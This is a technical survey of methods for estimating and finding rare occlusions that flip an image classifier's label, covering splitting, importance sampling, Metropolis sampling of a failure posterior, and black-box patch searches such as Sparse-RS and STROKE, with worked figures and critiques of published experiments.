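Step 1 is easy to adapt. One can draw from a prior that favours small occlusions by picking rectangles uniformly and keeping each with probability exp(−O/σ²). The moves in step 4 then shift the corners instead of changing pixel values. Three rectangles have only twelve coordinates, while a digit has 784 pixels, so the space should be easier to explore.

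Ties in the score cause more trouble. A black rectangle over the black background of a digit changes nothing, so many occlusions can have exactly the same score as the uncovered image. Suppose 60% of draws have that score, while 4% score higher and 36% lower. The level that marks off the best tenth is then the tied score, and since Webb and colleagues keep every occlusion that scores at or above the level, 64% survive. In the next round, about 6% of the set scores above the tie and 94% is tied. The level stays the same, so all the occlusions survive and the recorded share is 1. The algorithm is then stuck, and its stopping rule doesn't help because the running product no longer falls.

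Walter showed that, in general, such ties can make the usual splitting estimate converge to a wrong value however many samples one uses. He gives corrected estimators, one of which works upwards from the lowest score. If r of the N samples tie for lowest, it replaces all r with samples that score strictly higher and multiplies the estimate by 1 − r/N. Another breaks ties at random. For occlusions, this means giving each one an extra random number between 0 and 1 and ranking tied occlusions by it. In the example, the best tenth would consist of the 4% above the tie and another 6% chosen at random from those tied, so the next level could rise above the tie. The extra number doesn't change the flip probability.

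Rounding produces further ties, because a very confident network may return a probability of exactly 1 for its top label. Raw scores avoid most of these ties. Under hard-label access, the only possible scores are flip and no flip, so splitting has no intermediate levels to use and offers no advantage.

Splitting can also lose a whole failure mode. In the four-region image, AC and BC are minimal flipping occlusions. If covering part of A lowers the margin early and covering B matters only near the end, the first few rounds may discard every occlusion close to BC, and small moves are unlikely to bring one back. The estimate is then too low and the surviving flips all look alike, which is a problem when estimating how many failure modes remain undiscovered. More generally, Tit and colleagues describe how rare-event estimates tend to be too low, with a few large overestimates making up the difference.

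Their own method replaces the hard levels with weights. An occlusion whose score is v below 0 gets a weight proportional to exp(−βv), and β rises each round until only occlusions that flip the label count. Tied occlusions get equal weights, so this version shouldn't stall in the same way. The method also uses the network's gradient to choose moves. On an artificial problem with a known failure probability of 10⁻¹², the gradient made the estimates far more accurate for the same computation, and the variant without it did badly. At 10⁻⁶ the advantage was smaller. Rectangles on whole pixels have no gradient with respect to position, but Guo and colleagues' formula for partly covered pixels would provide one if the researcher had access to the network's internals.

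### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, an alternative to climbing through levels, draws more often where flips are likely and corrects for it afterwards. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*. It draws each occlusion θ from another distribution q instead of π, and counts each flip as π(θ)/q(θ) instead of 1. If a face recogniser's flips cluster around the nose, q could place half of all rectangles there, and each flip there would count for correspondingly less. The average is correct as long as q can produce every flip that π can.

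If a second cluster of flips lies around the eyes and q almost never covers them, the estimate can be badly wrong. Most runs will miss those flips, and any that are found will get a very large weight. Drawing half the occlusions from the original prior limits the error by keeping every weight at or below 2, but flips around the eyes remain as hard to find as with plain sampling, or slightly harder.

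Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that leaving out the less likely clusters often does little harm. With a realistic number of draws, hits with enormous weights are very rare, and the missing clusters add little to the total probability. Their proof assumes that the less likely clusters become negligible as the event gets rarer, which nobody has shown for occlusions. Someone who wants to find different failures would also still miss those clusters, even if their probability is small.

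*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that any search for failures can become an importance sampler if its sampling ratios can be computed. For occlusions, this requires knowing the probability that the search would propose each rectangle it tried. That probability is easy to compute when the search samples from a fixed distribution around the nose, but usually impractical to compute when the search adapts after every query.

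### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) replace the margin with a learned score. They train a second network on examples of failures and non-failures, measure how close a new input lies to the known failures, and use that distance to set the levels. On 100 perturbed MNIST digits, a reference run with a million draws per digit gave an average failure probability of 0.403%. The five versions of SCARCE came within about 0.001 percentage points of that figure, while a conventional splitting method gave 0.96%.

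The comparison overstates SCARCE's advantage. SCARCE used at least 660,000 queries, whereas plain sampling needs only about 25,000 to measure a probability of 0.4% with a relative error of 10%. The conventional method's large error also came from a badly set threshold. The margin's threshold for a flip is exactly 0, so it needs no tuning. A learned score could help where the margin gives little guidance, but it must be trained on examples of failures, which the researcher lacks for a sturdy image.

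Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, fix a patch's position and estimate what share of its possible colourings leave the label unchanged. Their program, PREMAP2, uses linear bounds on the network to find sets of colourings that provably keep the label, then estimates the size of those sets by sampling. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem according to whether a particular ReLU is on or off. Unlike the previous version, it works on convolutional networks.

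However, nearly all colourings of a patch look like random static, and a black square is only one colouring. Even if 99.9% of colourings provably keep the label, the black square may be among the remaining 0.1%.

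## How does a Markov chain find the occlusions that flip a label?

When flips are rare, nearly every occlusion drawn by plain sampling fails to change the label, and each new one is drawn independently of the last. A Markov chain instead produces each new occlusion by making a small change to the current one. If the rule for accepting changes favours wrong labels, the chain can visit flips much more often than plain sampling does. Fawzi and Frossard used such a chain to collect occlusions that fool a classifier.

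### The distribution to sample from

Fawzi and Frossard treat the classifier as if it drew its label at random from its own class probabilities. Under an occlusion θ, it then gives a wrong label with probability

e(θ) = 1 − f_ℓ(x′),

where ℓ is the true label and x′ the occluded image. Suppose someone draws an occlusion from the prior π and the classifier draws a wrong label. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the occlusion was θ is

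P(θ | wrong label) = e(θ) π(θ) / Z.

An occlusion has a high probability under the failure posterior if its prior probability is high and the classifier has little confidence in the right label. The normalising constant Z is the sum of e(θ)π(θ) over all occlusions, which equals 1 minus the average robustness.

### The Metropolis algorithm

Fawzi and Frossard sample from the failure posterior with the Metropolis algorithm, which physicists published in 1953:

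1. Start with a random occlusion θ.
2. Propose a new occlusion θ′ by adding a small random amount to each coordinate of the rectangles.
3. Run the classifier on the new image and compute r = e(θ′)π(θ′) / (e(θ)π(θ)).
4. If r is at least 1, move to θ′. Otherwise, move with probability r. If the chain doesn't move, record θ again.
5. Go back to step 2.

Each round takes one query, because the value for the current occlusion is already known.

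Suppose the current occlusion covers 1,000 pixels and has an error probability of 0.02, and the proposed one covers 1,500 pixels and has an error probability of 0.30. With a prior proportional to exp(−O/2000), where O is the number of covered pixels, the larger area multiplies the weight by exp(−0.25), or about 0.78, and the higher error probability multiplies it by 15. The new weight is 11.7 times the old one, so the chain moves. If it later proposes the reverse step, it accepts with probability 1/11.7, or about one time in twelve. The chain can therefore leave a good occlusion, which a search that accepted only improvements could not.

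The full formula also multiplies r by q(θ|θ′)/q(θ′|θ), where q(θ′|θ) is the probability of proposing θ′ from θ. This corrects for proposals that are more likely in one direction than in the other. Fawzi and Frossard use Gaussian steps, which are equally likely in both directions, so the factor is 1.

The algorithm doesn't need to compute Z, because 1/Z would appear in both the numerator and the denominator of r and cancel. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) lists this among the method's main advantages. Computing Z exactly for three rectangles would take one query for each of the 4.3 × 10²⁵ combinations. The prior doesn't have to sum to 1 either, so an expression like exp(−O/2000) can go directly into the ratio.

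The acceptance rule keeps the chain's visits in proportion to the occlusions' weights. Suppose one occlusion has three times the weight of another, and the algorithm proposes each from the other equally often. It always accepts a move to the heavier one and accepts the reverse move a third of the time. If the chain is at the heavier occlusion three times as often, equally many moves go each way, a property called detailed balance, and the proportions stay the same. To converge to its target from almost any start, the chain must also be able to reach every part of the target and must not move in a fixed cycle (Roodaki, Bect and Fleury, 2011, *Note on the computation of the Metropolis-Hastings ratio for Birth-or-Death moves*). These conditions don't guarantee that it converges quickly.

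### Most samples may not be flips

The failure posterior also gives some probability to occlusions that don't change the label, because softmax never gives the true label a probability of exactly 1, except through rounding. There may be so many of these occlusions that together they have more probability than the ones that flip the label.

Suppose 99.9% of the prior probability lies on occlusions with an error probability of 0.01 and 0.1% on occlusions with an error probability of 0.9, and only the second group flips the label. The first group has a total weight of 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999, and the second 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. Flips therefore make up 0.0009/0.01089, or about 8%, of the chain's samples, which is about 80 times the 0.1% expected under plain sampling. The other 92% of the chain's samples still have the original label.

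Fawzi and Frossard compare the chain with another way to sample the same distribution, drawing occlusions from the prior and keeping each with probability e(θ). They describe the chain as much more efficient but give no measurements. In this example, the alternative needs about 1,100 queries per flip, even more than plain sampling, because it rejects a tenth of the flips it draws. A converged chain would need about twelve, but successive flips are often nearly the same occlusion, so the real gain is smaller.

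According to a footnote in their paper, they kept only the samples with a wrong label and chose the displayed pictures at random from those. This filter works well. After a flip, the true label's confidence is at most ½, so e(θ) lies between ½ and 1 for every flip. The filtered sample can therefore change the relative frequency of any two flips under the prior by at most a factor of two. Weighting each flip by 1/e(θ) would remove this distortion.

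### The face experiment

Fawzi and Frossard tested occlusions on VGG-Face. Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman presented this network in *Deep Face Recognition*. They assembled 2.6 million images of more than 2,600 people to train it. Each occlusion consisted of three black rectangles. The proposal added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 pixels to every coordinate, and the chain ran for 1,000 iterations.

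Their figure shows each original face with three occlusions that changed its label. One occlusion, for instance, changed the label from Aamir Khan to Craig Robinson. They were surprised that such simple occlusions caused such obvious mistakes. A small box over the nose was often enough to change the label, so they inferred that the nose is an important feature for the network.

These results are only examples. Fawzi and Frossard don't report how many faces they tried, what share of the 1,000 samples changed the label, or how much of each image the rectangles covered. Their supplement adds no figures for the face experiment.

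The claim about noses also needs a comparison with boxes elsewhere. If the corners of a rectangle are uniformly random, it covers the centre of the image 25% of the time but an average pixel only 11% of the time. In a centred portrait, the nose is close to the middle, so random rectangles would often cover it even if the label were no more sensitive to the nose than to other parts of the face. A fairer test would move a box of fixed size over the whole face and compare the flips at each position.

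The filter also matters more with so many people to choose from. Suppose an occlusion leaves the right person with a probability of 20% and nobody else with more than 5%. The error probability is 0.8, yet the label is still correct. Another occlusion leaves the right person at 45% and a rival at 50%. It flips the label, but its error probability is only 0.55. If the prior gives both occlusions the same weight, the chain visits the first more often than the second.

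### The printed prior hardly favours small occlusions

The paper gives the prior for this experiment as exp(−O/σ²) with σ = 2000, which divides the number of covered pixels, O, by four million. A 224 by 224 image has only 50,176 pixels. The table compares the printed prior with one that divides O by 2,000 instead. Both give an empty occlusion a weight of 1.

| Occluded area | Weight as printed | Weight if divided by 2,000 |
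|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9997 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.999 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.994 | 0.000004 |
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.00000000001 |

The prior as printed gives a completely black image almost the same weight as an uncovered one. A single rectangle covers about 11% of the image on average, the same as if the prior did not favor small rectangles. Dividing by 2,000 would reduce this average to a little over 2%.

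Three rectangles drawn from the printed prior together cover about 28% of the image, after allowing for overlap. The failure posterior would probably raise that figure, because covering more of a face usually makes the network less confident. The printed prior therefore doesn't easily explain the relatively small boxes in the paper. Fawzi and Frossard may have used a scale of 2,000 pixels and written the formula incorrectly, or the boxes may be small for another reason, such as where the chain started. Anyone repeating the experiment should try both versions of the prior and report the occluded areas.

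### How the prior favours minimal occlusions

The four-region image shows what a stronger prior does. Six occlusions flip its label: AC, BC, ABC, ACD, BCD and ABCD. Give each hidden region a weight w, so that an occlusion hiding two regions has weight w² and one hiding three has w³. If the target includes only flips, the total weight is 2w² + 3w³ + w⁴, and the two minimal occlusions, AC and BC, hold a share of

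2 / (2 + 3w + w²).

| w | AC and BC | The three that hide three regions | ABCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 40% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 0.4% |

If each region were a quarter of a 224 by 224 image, Fawzi and Frossard's printed prior would give w = 0.997, and the minimal occlusions' share would still be only 33%. A scale of 2,000 pixels would give w = 0.002 and raise their share to 99.7%.

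A chain can sample this target by picking one of the four regions at random and proposing to cover it if it's visible, or uncover it if it's hidden. It rejects any proposal that restores the original label. Otherwise, it always accepts uncovering a region and accepts covering one with probability w. Restricting the target to flips doesn't require computing a new normalising constant, as *Markov Chain Monte Carlo on Finite State Spaces* (2019) notes for restricted distributions in general.

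From AC, the chain can only cover B or D, because uncovering A or C would restore the label. To reach BC, it has to cover B and then uncover A. With w = 0.1, the chance that it covers B in a given step is ¼ × 0.1, or 2.5%, so the weight that favours small occlusions also makes it harder to get from one minimal occlusion to the other.

When the target includes occlusions that don't flip the label, strengthening the prior makes the sampled flips smaller but also raises the share of small occlusions that leave the label unchanged. Suppose the error probability is 0.9 for the six flips and 0.01 for the other ten occlusions. At w = 1, flips make up 98% of the failure posterior. At w = 0.1, where the prior is stronger, they make up 59%, and the empty occlusion alone accounts for 28%.

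### Sharper targets

A target that includes only flips avoids this problem, but the chain must start at a flip. If it starts elsewhere, the current occlusion and nearly all the proposals have zero weight, so the chain gets no guidance. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, describe the same difficulty when failures of control systems are rare. They replace the sudden jump between safe and failing cases with a smooth logistic curve.

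For occlusions, such a curve could use the margin s, the raw score of the best rival label minus that of the original label. Each occlusion would get the weight

π(θ) / (1 + exp(−s/β)).

A small β makes the curve steep, so nearly all the weight falls on flips. With only two labels and β = 1, the formula gives exactly the failure posterior's weight, because softmax is then the same logistic curve. Fawzi and Frossard's target is therefore a fairly gentle member of this family. With a lower β, the chain spends more of its time among flips and is still guided toward them when it is elsewhere.

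*Bayes-TrEx* uses a bell curve. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, looked for images to which a classifier gives a chosen confidence, such as 100% for "one sphere". A random walk almost never hits an exact confidence, so they accept values close to it. Applied to occlusions, the weight for a chosen class c and a desired confidence of 1 would be

π(θ) × exp(−(f_c(x′) − 1)² / (2σ²)).

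Booth and colleagues set σ to 0.05 in all their experiments. A smaller σ keeps the samples closer to the desired confidence but makes the distribution harder to explore. This σ measures a difference in confidence and is unrelated to the σ in Fawzi and Frossard's prior. Since c can be any label, the same formula would also work for targeted flips.

In one study, researchers changed whole images instead of covering parts of them. They used a random-walk Metropolis chain to change properties such as position and colour in computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and stopped it after 500 samples. In one scene without any spheres, the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was exactly one. When the researchers removed a small red cylinder, the classifier's confidence fell to 0.1%. The chain also found scenes without cylinders in which the classifier was confident that there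 were two. The classifier never made this mistake with high confidence on 15,000 test images.

When Booth and colleagues searched realistic digits from a generative model, the chain rarely found one for which the classifier gave two labels equal probability. To find out why, they trained another classifier to give two labels equal probability on every digit. The same sampler then succeeded for all ten pairs of labels they tried. They concluded that few sharp digits had equal probabilities for two labels under the original classifier. The test shows that the sampler can find such digits when they are common, but it could still miss a few rare ones.

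Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, use a bell curve too, but centre it on the boundary of failure. They measure a distance Δ to the nearest failure, which is zero for anything that already fails, and give each case the weight

π(θ) × exp(−Δ² / (2ε)).

For an occlusion, Δ could be the original label's lead over its best rival, or zero once the rival is ahead. Every flip then keeps its prior weight, however confident the classifier is in the wrong label. Under *Bayes-TrEx*, a flip with 0.99 confidence counts for more than one with 0.6. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) multiplies the prior by the exponential of a cost. If that cost is the rival's margin over the original label, the weight keeps rising as the flip becomes more severe.

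The next table applies these weights to the earlier example, in which occlusions that flip the label have 0.1% of the prior probability. The table assumes that one rival label has all the probability that the true label doesn't, and Δ is a difference in probability.

| Weight, apart from the prior | Share of samples that are flips |
|---|---|
| None (plain sampling) | 0.1% |
| Error probability, as in Fawzi and Frossard | 8% |
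| Bell curve on the distance to a flip, ε = 0.1 | 11% |
| Exponential of the margin | 47% |
| Logistic curve of the margin, β = 0.5 | 91% |
| Bell curve on the distance to a flip, ε = 0.01 | over 99.9% |
| Bell curve on the rival's confidence, σ = 0.05 | over 99.9% |

Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer found that values of ε between 0.01 and 0.1 worked well on their problems. For occlusions, the two ends of that range give very different samples, so ε needs tuning. The right value also depends on the units of the lead, because a lead measured in raw scores can be much larger than 1 and would then need a larger ε.

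A target sharp enough to produce a high share of flips may keep a chain that has found one group of flips from ever reaching another, because the chain rarely accepts steps that lower the rival's confidence. Suppose a step would lower that confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 and leave the prior unchanged. The chain accepts it 78% of the time under Fawzi and Frossard's target, but only about once in nine million times under the *Bayes-TrEx* target.

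Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer tested their method on three simulated control systems, not on images. They counted a sample as a failure if a pendulum fell over, a car hit a pedestrian or a lunar lander came down too hard. Failures made up 98% of their chains' samples for the pendulum, 78% for the car and 16% for the lander, compared with 0.3%, 0.05% and 0.003% for plain sampling. Most of the lander samples were not failures even with a smoothed target, so a filter like Fawzi and Frossard's is still necessary. Gradients also guided these chains, but a chain of hard-edged rectangles can't use them.

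### Gradients need soft masks

A random walk proposes steps without knowing which direction is promising. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer used, follows the gradient of the target to take longer steps that the chain is still likely to accept. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, one of the samplers in Dawson and Fan's tests, is simpler. It proposes

θ′ = θ + τ ∇log t(θ) + √(2τ) × noise,

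where t(θ) is the target's weight and τ sets the step size. The middle term pushes the proposal towards higher weights. The usual acceptance rule follows, including the factor for unequal proposals, because the push makes one direction more likely than the other.

Gradients can't guide the placement of a black rectangle that covers only whole pixels. Moving the rectangle's left edge by a tenth of a pixel usually changes nothing in the image, so the derivative is zero. When the edge reaches the next column, a whole strip of pixels turns black at once, and the derivative doesn't exist there. Smoothing the target doesn't help, because the jump happens in the image before the classifier computes any score.

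A soft mask lets pixels be partly covered. In one dimension, an occlusion from a to b could cover the pixel at position u by the fraction

m(u) = S((u − a)/h) × S((b − u)/h), where S(v) = 1/(1 + exp(−v)).

If h is 2 pixels and the occlusion is wide, a pixel 2 pixels inside the edge is 73% covered, and one 2 pixels outside is 27% covered. Multiplying a horizontal and a vertical mask gives a soft rectangle. Moving an edge slightly now changes nearby pixels slightly, so the network's gradient can show whether the move helps. The mask that Guo and colleagues used for positions between pixels has the same effect with a much narrower edge.

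The gradient still depends only on pixels near the edges. If these already have the fill's colour, the gradient is zero, even if an important feature lies 40 pixels away. A larger h widens the strip of pixels that affect the gradient, but it also makes the occlusion less like a real black box, so any flip found with a soft mask needs to be checked with a hard one. Computing the gradient also requires access to the network's internals, whereas the Metropolis algorithm needs only class probabilities.

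Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, used soft placement to find where a patterned sticker fools a face-recognition network. They trained a second network, rather than running a chain, to output a mixture of bell curves over the sticker's position and rotation, with a term in the objective that stops the mixture from shrinking to a single point. They had first tried the sticker at every position on a grid over 100 faces. The successful positions formed clusters, which partly overlapped between four recognition models. Clusters help a chain with small steps, since positions next to one that flips the label often flip it too. But Wei and colleagues kept the sticker off the facial features, so their maps can't confirm that the nose matters.

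Whether gradients are worth the effort depends largely on the number of coordinates. Dawson and Fan found that gradient-based samplers usually converge faster, especially when there are many coordinates, but warn that large jumps in the target can slow these samplers down. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) likewise notes that chains without gradients struggle in high dimensions, and trains a generative model to produce failures instead. A random walk can probably handle the twelve coordinates of three black rectangles. Twenty of the thin coloured bars in *STROKE* would have 120 coordinates even with fixed length and width, because each bar needs two for position, one for angle and three for colour.

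### Changing the number of rectangles

Fawzi and Frossard always used three rectangles, but one may be enough to flip the label of some images, and others may need five. A chain can change the number of rectangles as it runs. *An extension to reversible jump Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the method Peter Green published in 1995 for finding sudden changes in a signal. In each round, the algorithm chooses at random whether to add a change point (a birth), remove one (a death), shift one, or alter the signal's height. For occlusions, the corresponding moves would be to add, remove, shift or recolour a rectangle.

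Births and deaths need their own acceptance ratio. Roodaki and colleagues give it for a birth that draws a new component s* from a distribution q and inserts it at a random place in the list:

r = [t(θ′) / t(θ)] × [p_death(θ′) / p_birth(θ)] × 1/q(s*).

Here p_birth and p_death are the probabilities of trying each kind of move. The ratio for a death is the reciprocal of the ratio for a birth. A birth could insert the new component in any of k + 1 places, and a death could remove any of k + 1 components, so these two factors cancel. It is easy to get this ratio wrong. Roodaki and colleagues found an error in the ratio in a pioneering 1999 signal-processing paper, and most of the later papers that relied on it had copied the mistake. An extra 1/(k + 1) in the formula above would make the chain visit lists of three rectangles only a sixth as often as it should, compared with lists of one.

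For black rectangles, the formula simplifies if each birth draws uniformly from all 635 million rectangles and the prior on a rectangle depends only on its area, because the 635 million then cancels. Suppose also that births and deaths are equally likely and the prior doesn't favor any number of rectangles. If a new rectangle covers 500 more pixels and the prior's scale is 2,000 pixels, the added area multiplies r by 0.78. If the rectangle also raises the error probability from 0.02 to 0.03, r is 1.17, so the chain accepts it.

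A new rectangle that lies entirely under an existing one changes no pixels, so r is 1 and the chain always accepts it. The prior should also penalise the number of rectangles to stop hidden ones from accumulating. For example, if each extra rectangle halves the prior weight, the chain accepts a hidden one only half the time.

Most births in a large image will put a rectangle where it doesn't help change the label. *Seeing Around Corners with Edge-Resolved Transient Imaging* (2020) reports the same problem in reconstructing hidden rooms from an unknown number of flat surfaces. A surface proposed at random is seldom in the right place, so the chain often rejects it. Its sampler therefore has additional moves called dilation and erosion. For occlusions, one could slide a square over the image, then propose new rectangles more often where the square lowered the classifier's confidence. This would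 waste fewer queries, and the factor 1/q(s*) would correct for the uneven proposals so that the chain keeps the same target.

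## How do greedy and random searches find a flip with few queries?

A search for a single flip can keep a change only if it brings the label closer to flipping, and stop at the first flip. This usually takes far fewer queries than a Markov chain, which has to accept some steps to less probable occlusions so that its samples follow the target distribution. But the flip the search finds isn't a random draw from the failure set, so it gives no estimate of how common flips are.

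A search that keeps only improvements can also get stuck. Suppose a box partly covers a dog's ear, and every small shift raises the classifier's confidence in "dog". The search will stay at the ear even if a box over the muzzle would flip the label. Searches can reduce this risk by trying large changes as well as small ones.

### A sampler and an optimiser with the same goal

Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches. They ran Fawzi and Frossard's Metropolis sampler with three grey rectangles for 10,000 queries and kept the best sample. They also trained a reinforcement-learning agent, a small recurrent network, to place three rectangles of the same kind. The agent picks the twelve coordinates one after another, each from a probability distribution that depends on the earlier choices. Training then makes choices that earned a high reward more likely. The reward is

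ln(1 − f_ℓ(x′)) − O/σ²,

which is the logarithm of the weight that Fawzi and Frossard's chain uses. The chain visits occlusions in proportion to that weight, while the agent looks for the occlusion with the highest weight.

The table gives results for ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, of which it labelled 72.8% correctly without any occlusion.

| Method | Accuracy left | Mean occluded area | Mean queries |
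|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler, grey rectangles | 0.4% | 18.1% | 10,000 |
| Agent, grey rectangles | 0.0% | 6.6% | 9,659 |
| Sampler, coloured rectangles | 0.2% | 16.9% | 10,000 |
| Agent, coloured rectangles | 0.0% | 5.4% | 9,681 |
| Sampler, up to four textured squares | 1.1% | 5.4% | 3,523 |
| Agent, up to four textured squares | 0.3% | 5.1% | 1,137 |

Both methods flipped the label of nearly every image, but the sampler's rectangles covered about three times as much of the image. Even a chain that works well will mostly visit large rectangles if it is weighted only weakly toward small areas, because there are far more large rectangles than small ones.

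With plain rectangles, the agent used only about 3% fewer queries than the sampler. It kept training until its reward levelled off, so its query count doesn't show how soon it found its first flip. With textured squares of fixed size, the agent stopped at the first flip and needed about a third as many queries as the sampler. The sampler also did much better with textured squares than with plain rectangles, so the search space mattered at least as much as the algorithm.

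### Random search

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler method without training. At each step, the search makes a random change to a single altered image, runs the classifier once and keeps the change only if the loss falls. The loss is the correct label's raw score minus the highest raw score of any other label, so it becomes negative when the label flips.

The patch version, Patch-RS, looks for both a location and a texture for one square patch of fixed size. It starts by painting 1,000 small squares at random on the patch, in colours whose red, green and blue values are each either 0 or at their maximum. It then alternates four texture steps with one location step:

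- A texture step paints a new square inside the patch. These squares shrink as the search goes on, and near the end the search changes only one colour channel of one pixel at a time.
- A location step shifts the whole patch by a random distance. At first the shift can be up to three quarters of the image's side in each direction. This limit falls steadily to zero, so the search explores the whole image before it settles on one place.

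With a 20×20-pixel patch, which covers 0.8% of the image, and up to 10,000 queries, Patch-RS flipped 79.5% of images on ResNet-50 and 87.8% on VGG16. Croce and colleagues also varied how often the search moved the patch rather than changing its texture. On ResNet-50, the success rate was 72.0% with nine location steps per texture step, 79.6% with equal numbers, and 78.4% with nine texture steps per location step. The search did worse when texture steps were rare, but the exact balance otherwise mattered little.

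A second version recolours single pixels scattered over the image instead of a patch, again in one of the eight extreme colours. Each step swaps some of these pixels for others. With 150 pixels, or 0.3% of the image, it flipped the label of every test image on ResNet-50, and half of the images took 49 queries or fewer. With 50 pixels, it still flipped 94.6%. Because so few scattered pixels hide almost nothing, the effect must come mainly from the colours and edges they add.

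Croce and colleagues also worked out why a random search can need so few queries. Imagine a classifier whose score is a sum of separate contributions from d pixels, each either altered or not. The search alters k pixels and swaps one at a time. The expected number of queries until all k belong to the m most useful pixels is

(d − k) k × Σ 1 / ((k − i)(m − i)), summed over i from 0 to k − 1.

In an image of 50,176 pixels, finding 150 that are all among the most useful tenth takes about 8,600 queries on average, compared with 50,176 to test every pixel separately. The search needs fewer queries because it accepts any pixel in that tenth rather than looking for the very best. This estimate treats the network's output as a sum of separate pixel effects, which is approximately true of real networks only for small changes. However, a real network's label often flips long before all the altered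 pixels are in the most useful tenth.

### Evolution and learned placement

In *IMPACT*, Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) allow patches to have irregular shapes and several separate pieces. Their method first uses differential evolution to search for the shape, location and texture together, then refines the texture with a second evolutionary method.

Differential evolution keeps a population of candidate solutions and combines them into new ones. *ColorFD* (2026), which describes an attack on systems that detect objects in aerial images, uses the rule

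v_i = x_r1 + F(x_best − x_i) + F(x_r2 − x_r3).

x_i is the candidate to improve, x_best is the best candidate so far, and the other three are random members of the population. F sets the step size. If F is 0.5 and the left edges of two random members are 20 pixels apart, the last term moves the new candidate's left edge by 10 pixels. The algorithm then mixes some coordinates of v_i with some of x_i and keeps the better of the old and new candidates. As the candidates become more alike, the steps shrink automatically. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) uses differential evolution under hard-label access.

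A search can also learn from earlier attempts which kinds of locations work. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) does this with Thompson sampling. The method describes each location by four features, such as how near it is to an object and how much the brightness varies there. It keeps a probability distribution over weights for how much each feature helps, draws one set of weights and tries the location that scores highest under them. It then updates the distribution with the result, so it explores while the weights are uncertain and later concentrates on the kinds of locations that have worked.

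They tested it on object detectors, not image classifiers, and the learned placement made little difference. On the detector YOLOv5, the full method suppressed the original top class in 77.5% of images, compared with 78.9% for a version without the location features. On Faster R-CNN, the figures were 89.7% and 89.6%. On image classifiers, Kimhi and colleagues got better results by aiming patches at the object, but their exhaustive search over locations found much better ones.

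### Adding and replacing coloured bars

The bars in *STROKE* need neither a population nor a texture. Gupta and colleagues build each occlusion in two phases:

1. In the add phase, the algorithm draws 25 bars with random positions, angles and colours. It tries each of them separately on the current image and keeps the one that leaves the original label with the lowest confidence. Then it draws another 25.
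2. The refine phase begins when the occluded area, averaged over all the images under attack, reaches the chosen limit. The algorithm removes one bar, puts the others back and tries 25 random replacements. It keeps a replacement only if the confidence is lower than it was with the old bar. Then it moves on to the next bar, and returns to the first after the last.

The search on each image stops as soon as the label flips, or after 10,000 queries at most. For a targeted flip, the algorithm maximises the classifier's confidence in the chosen label.

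The add phase keeps the best of the 25 bars even if all of them raise the confidence in the original label. It is therefore not strictly greedy, and the search can get past a point where no single new bar helps.

The objective also measures only the original label's probability, a flaw that the loss in *Sparse-RS* avoids. Suppose the best bar so far in a round leaves the original label at 35% and its strongest rival at 30%, and another bar then leaves them at 40% and 45%. The second bar flips the label, but the printed algorithm discards it because 40% is higher than 35%, and the algorithm checks for a flip only after this comparison. It would have kept the second bar if it had compared the original label's lead over its rival. The difference probably matters most for images where several labels have similar probabilities.

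The best of 25 random bars ranks, on average, in the top 4% of all possible bars. Drawing 50 would improve this to the top 2% but take twice as many queries per bar. On ResNet-50, with a nominal area of 2%, the success rate rose from 95.4% with 10 draws to 98.4% with 25 and 99.8% with 50. The mean number of queries was lowest with 25 draws, at 796, compared with 913 for 10 and 948 for 50.

Replacing bars helps most when the area limit is tight. With bars of 18 by 2 pixels on ResNet-50, the add phase alone flipped 64.0% of images at a nominal 1% area, and adding the refine phase raised this to 84.6%. At 2%, the success rate rose from 95.6% to 99.4%. But the version without refinement stopped at the area limit, while the full version could continue up to 10,000 queries, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of replacing bars from the effect of having more attempts. A fairer comparison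 would keep restarting the add phase from the uncovered image until it had used the same number of queries.

Random colours also make the search more effective, though most flips don't depend on having several colours. On ResNet-50, randomly coloured bars flipped 98.4% of images with a mean of 796 queries, compared with 95.2% and 1,125 queries for white bars alone. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, random colours raised the success rate from 91.4% to 95.2%.

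Hiding information may not explain most flips, since a white bar two pixels wide covers very little and adds a bright line with two sharp edges. The scattered pixels in *Sparse-RS* suggest the same. To measure the effect of hiding information alone, one could fill the bars with a blurred copy of the image, which would add much weaker edges. The shape doesn't have to be long and thin, since coloured circles of about the same area flipped 96.8% of images on ResNet-50.

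### How fair is the comparison?

Gupta and colleagues ran their method, IMPACT and Patch-RS on the same 500 ImageNet photographs with the same hardware. The classifier was ResNet-50, with a nominal area of 2% and a limit of 10,000 queries per search. Unsuccessful searches count as 10,000 queries in the mean. The fourth column gives the mean without those searches, calculated from the paper's success rates and means.

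| Method | Success rate | Mean queries, all images | Mean queries, successes only | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 646 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 437 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 863 | 0.77 |

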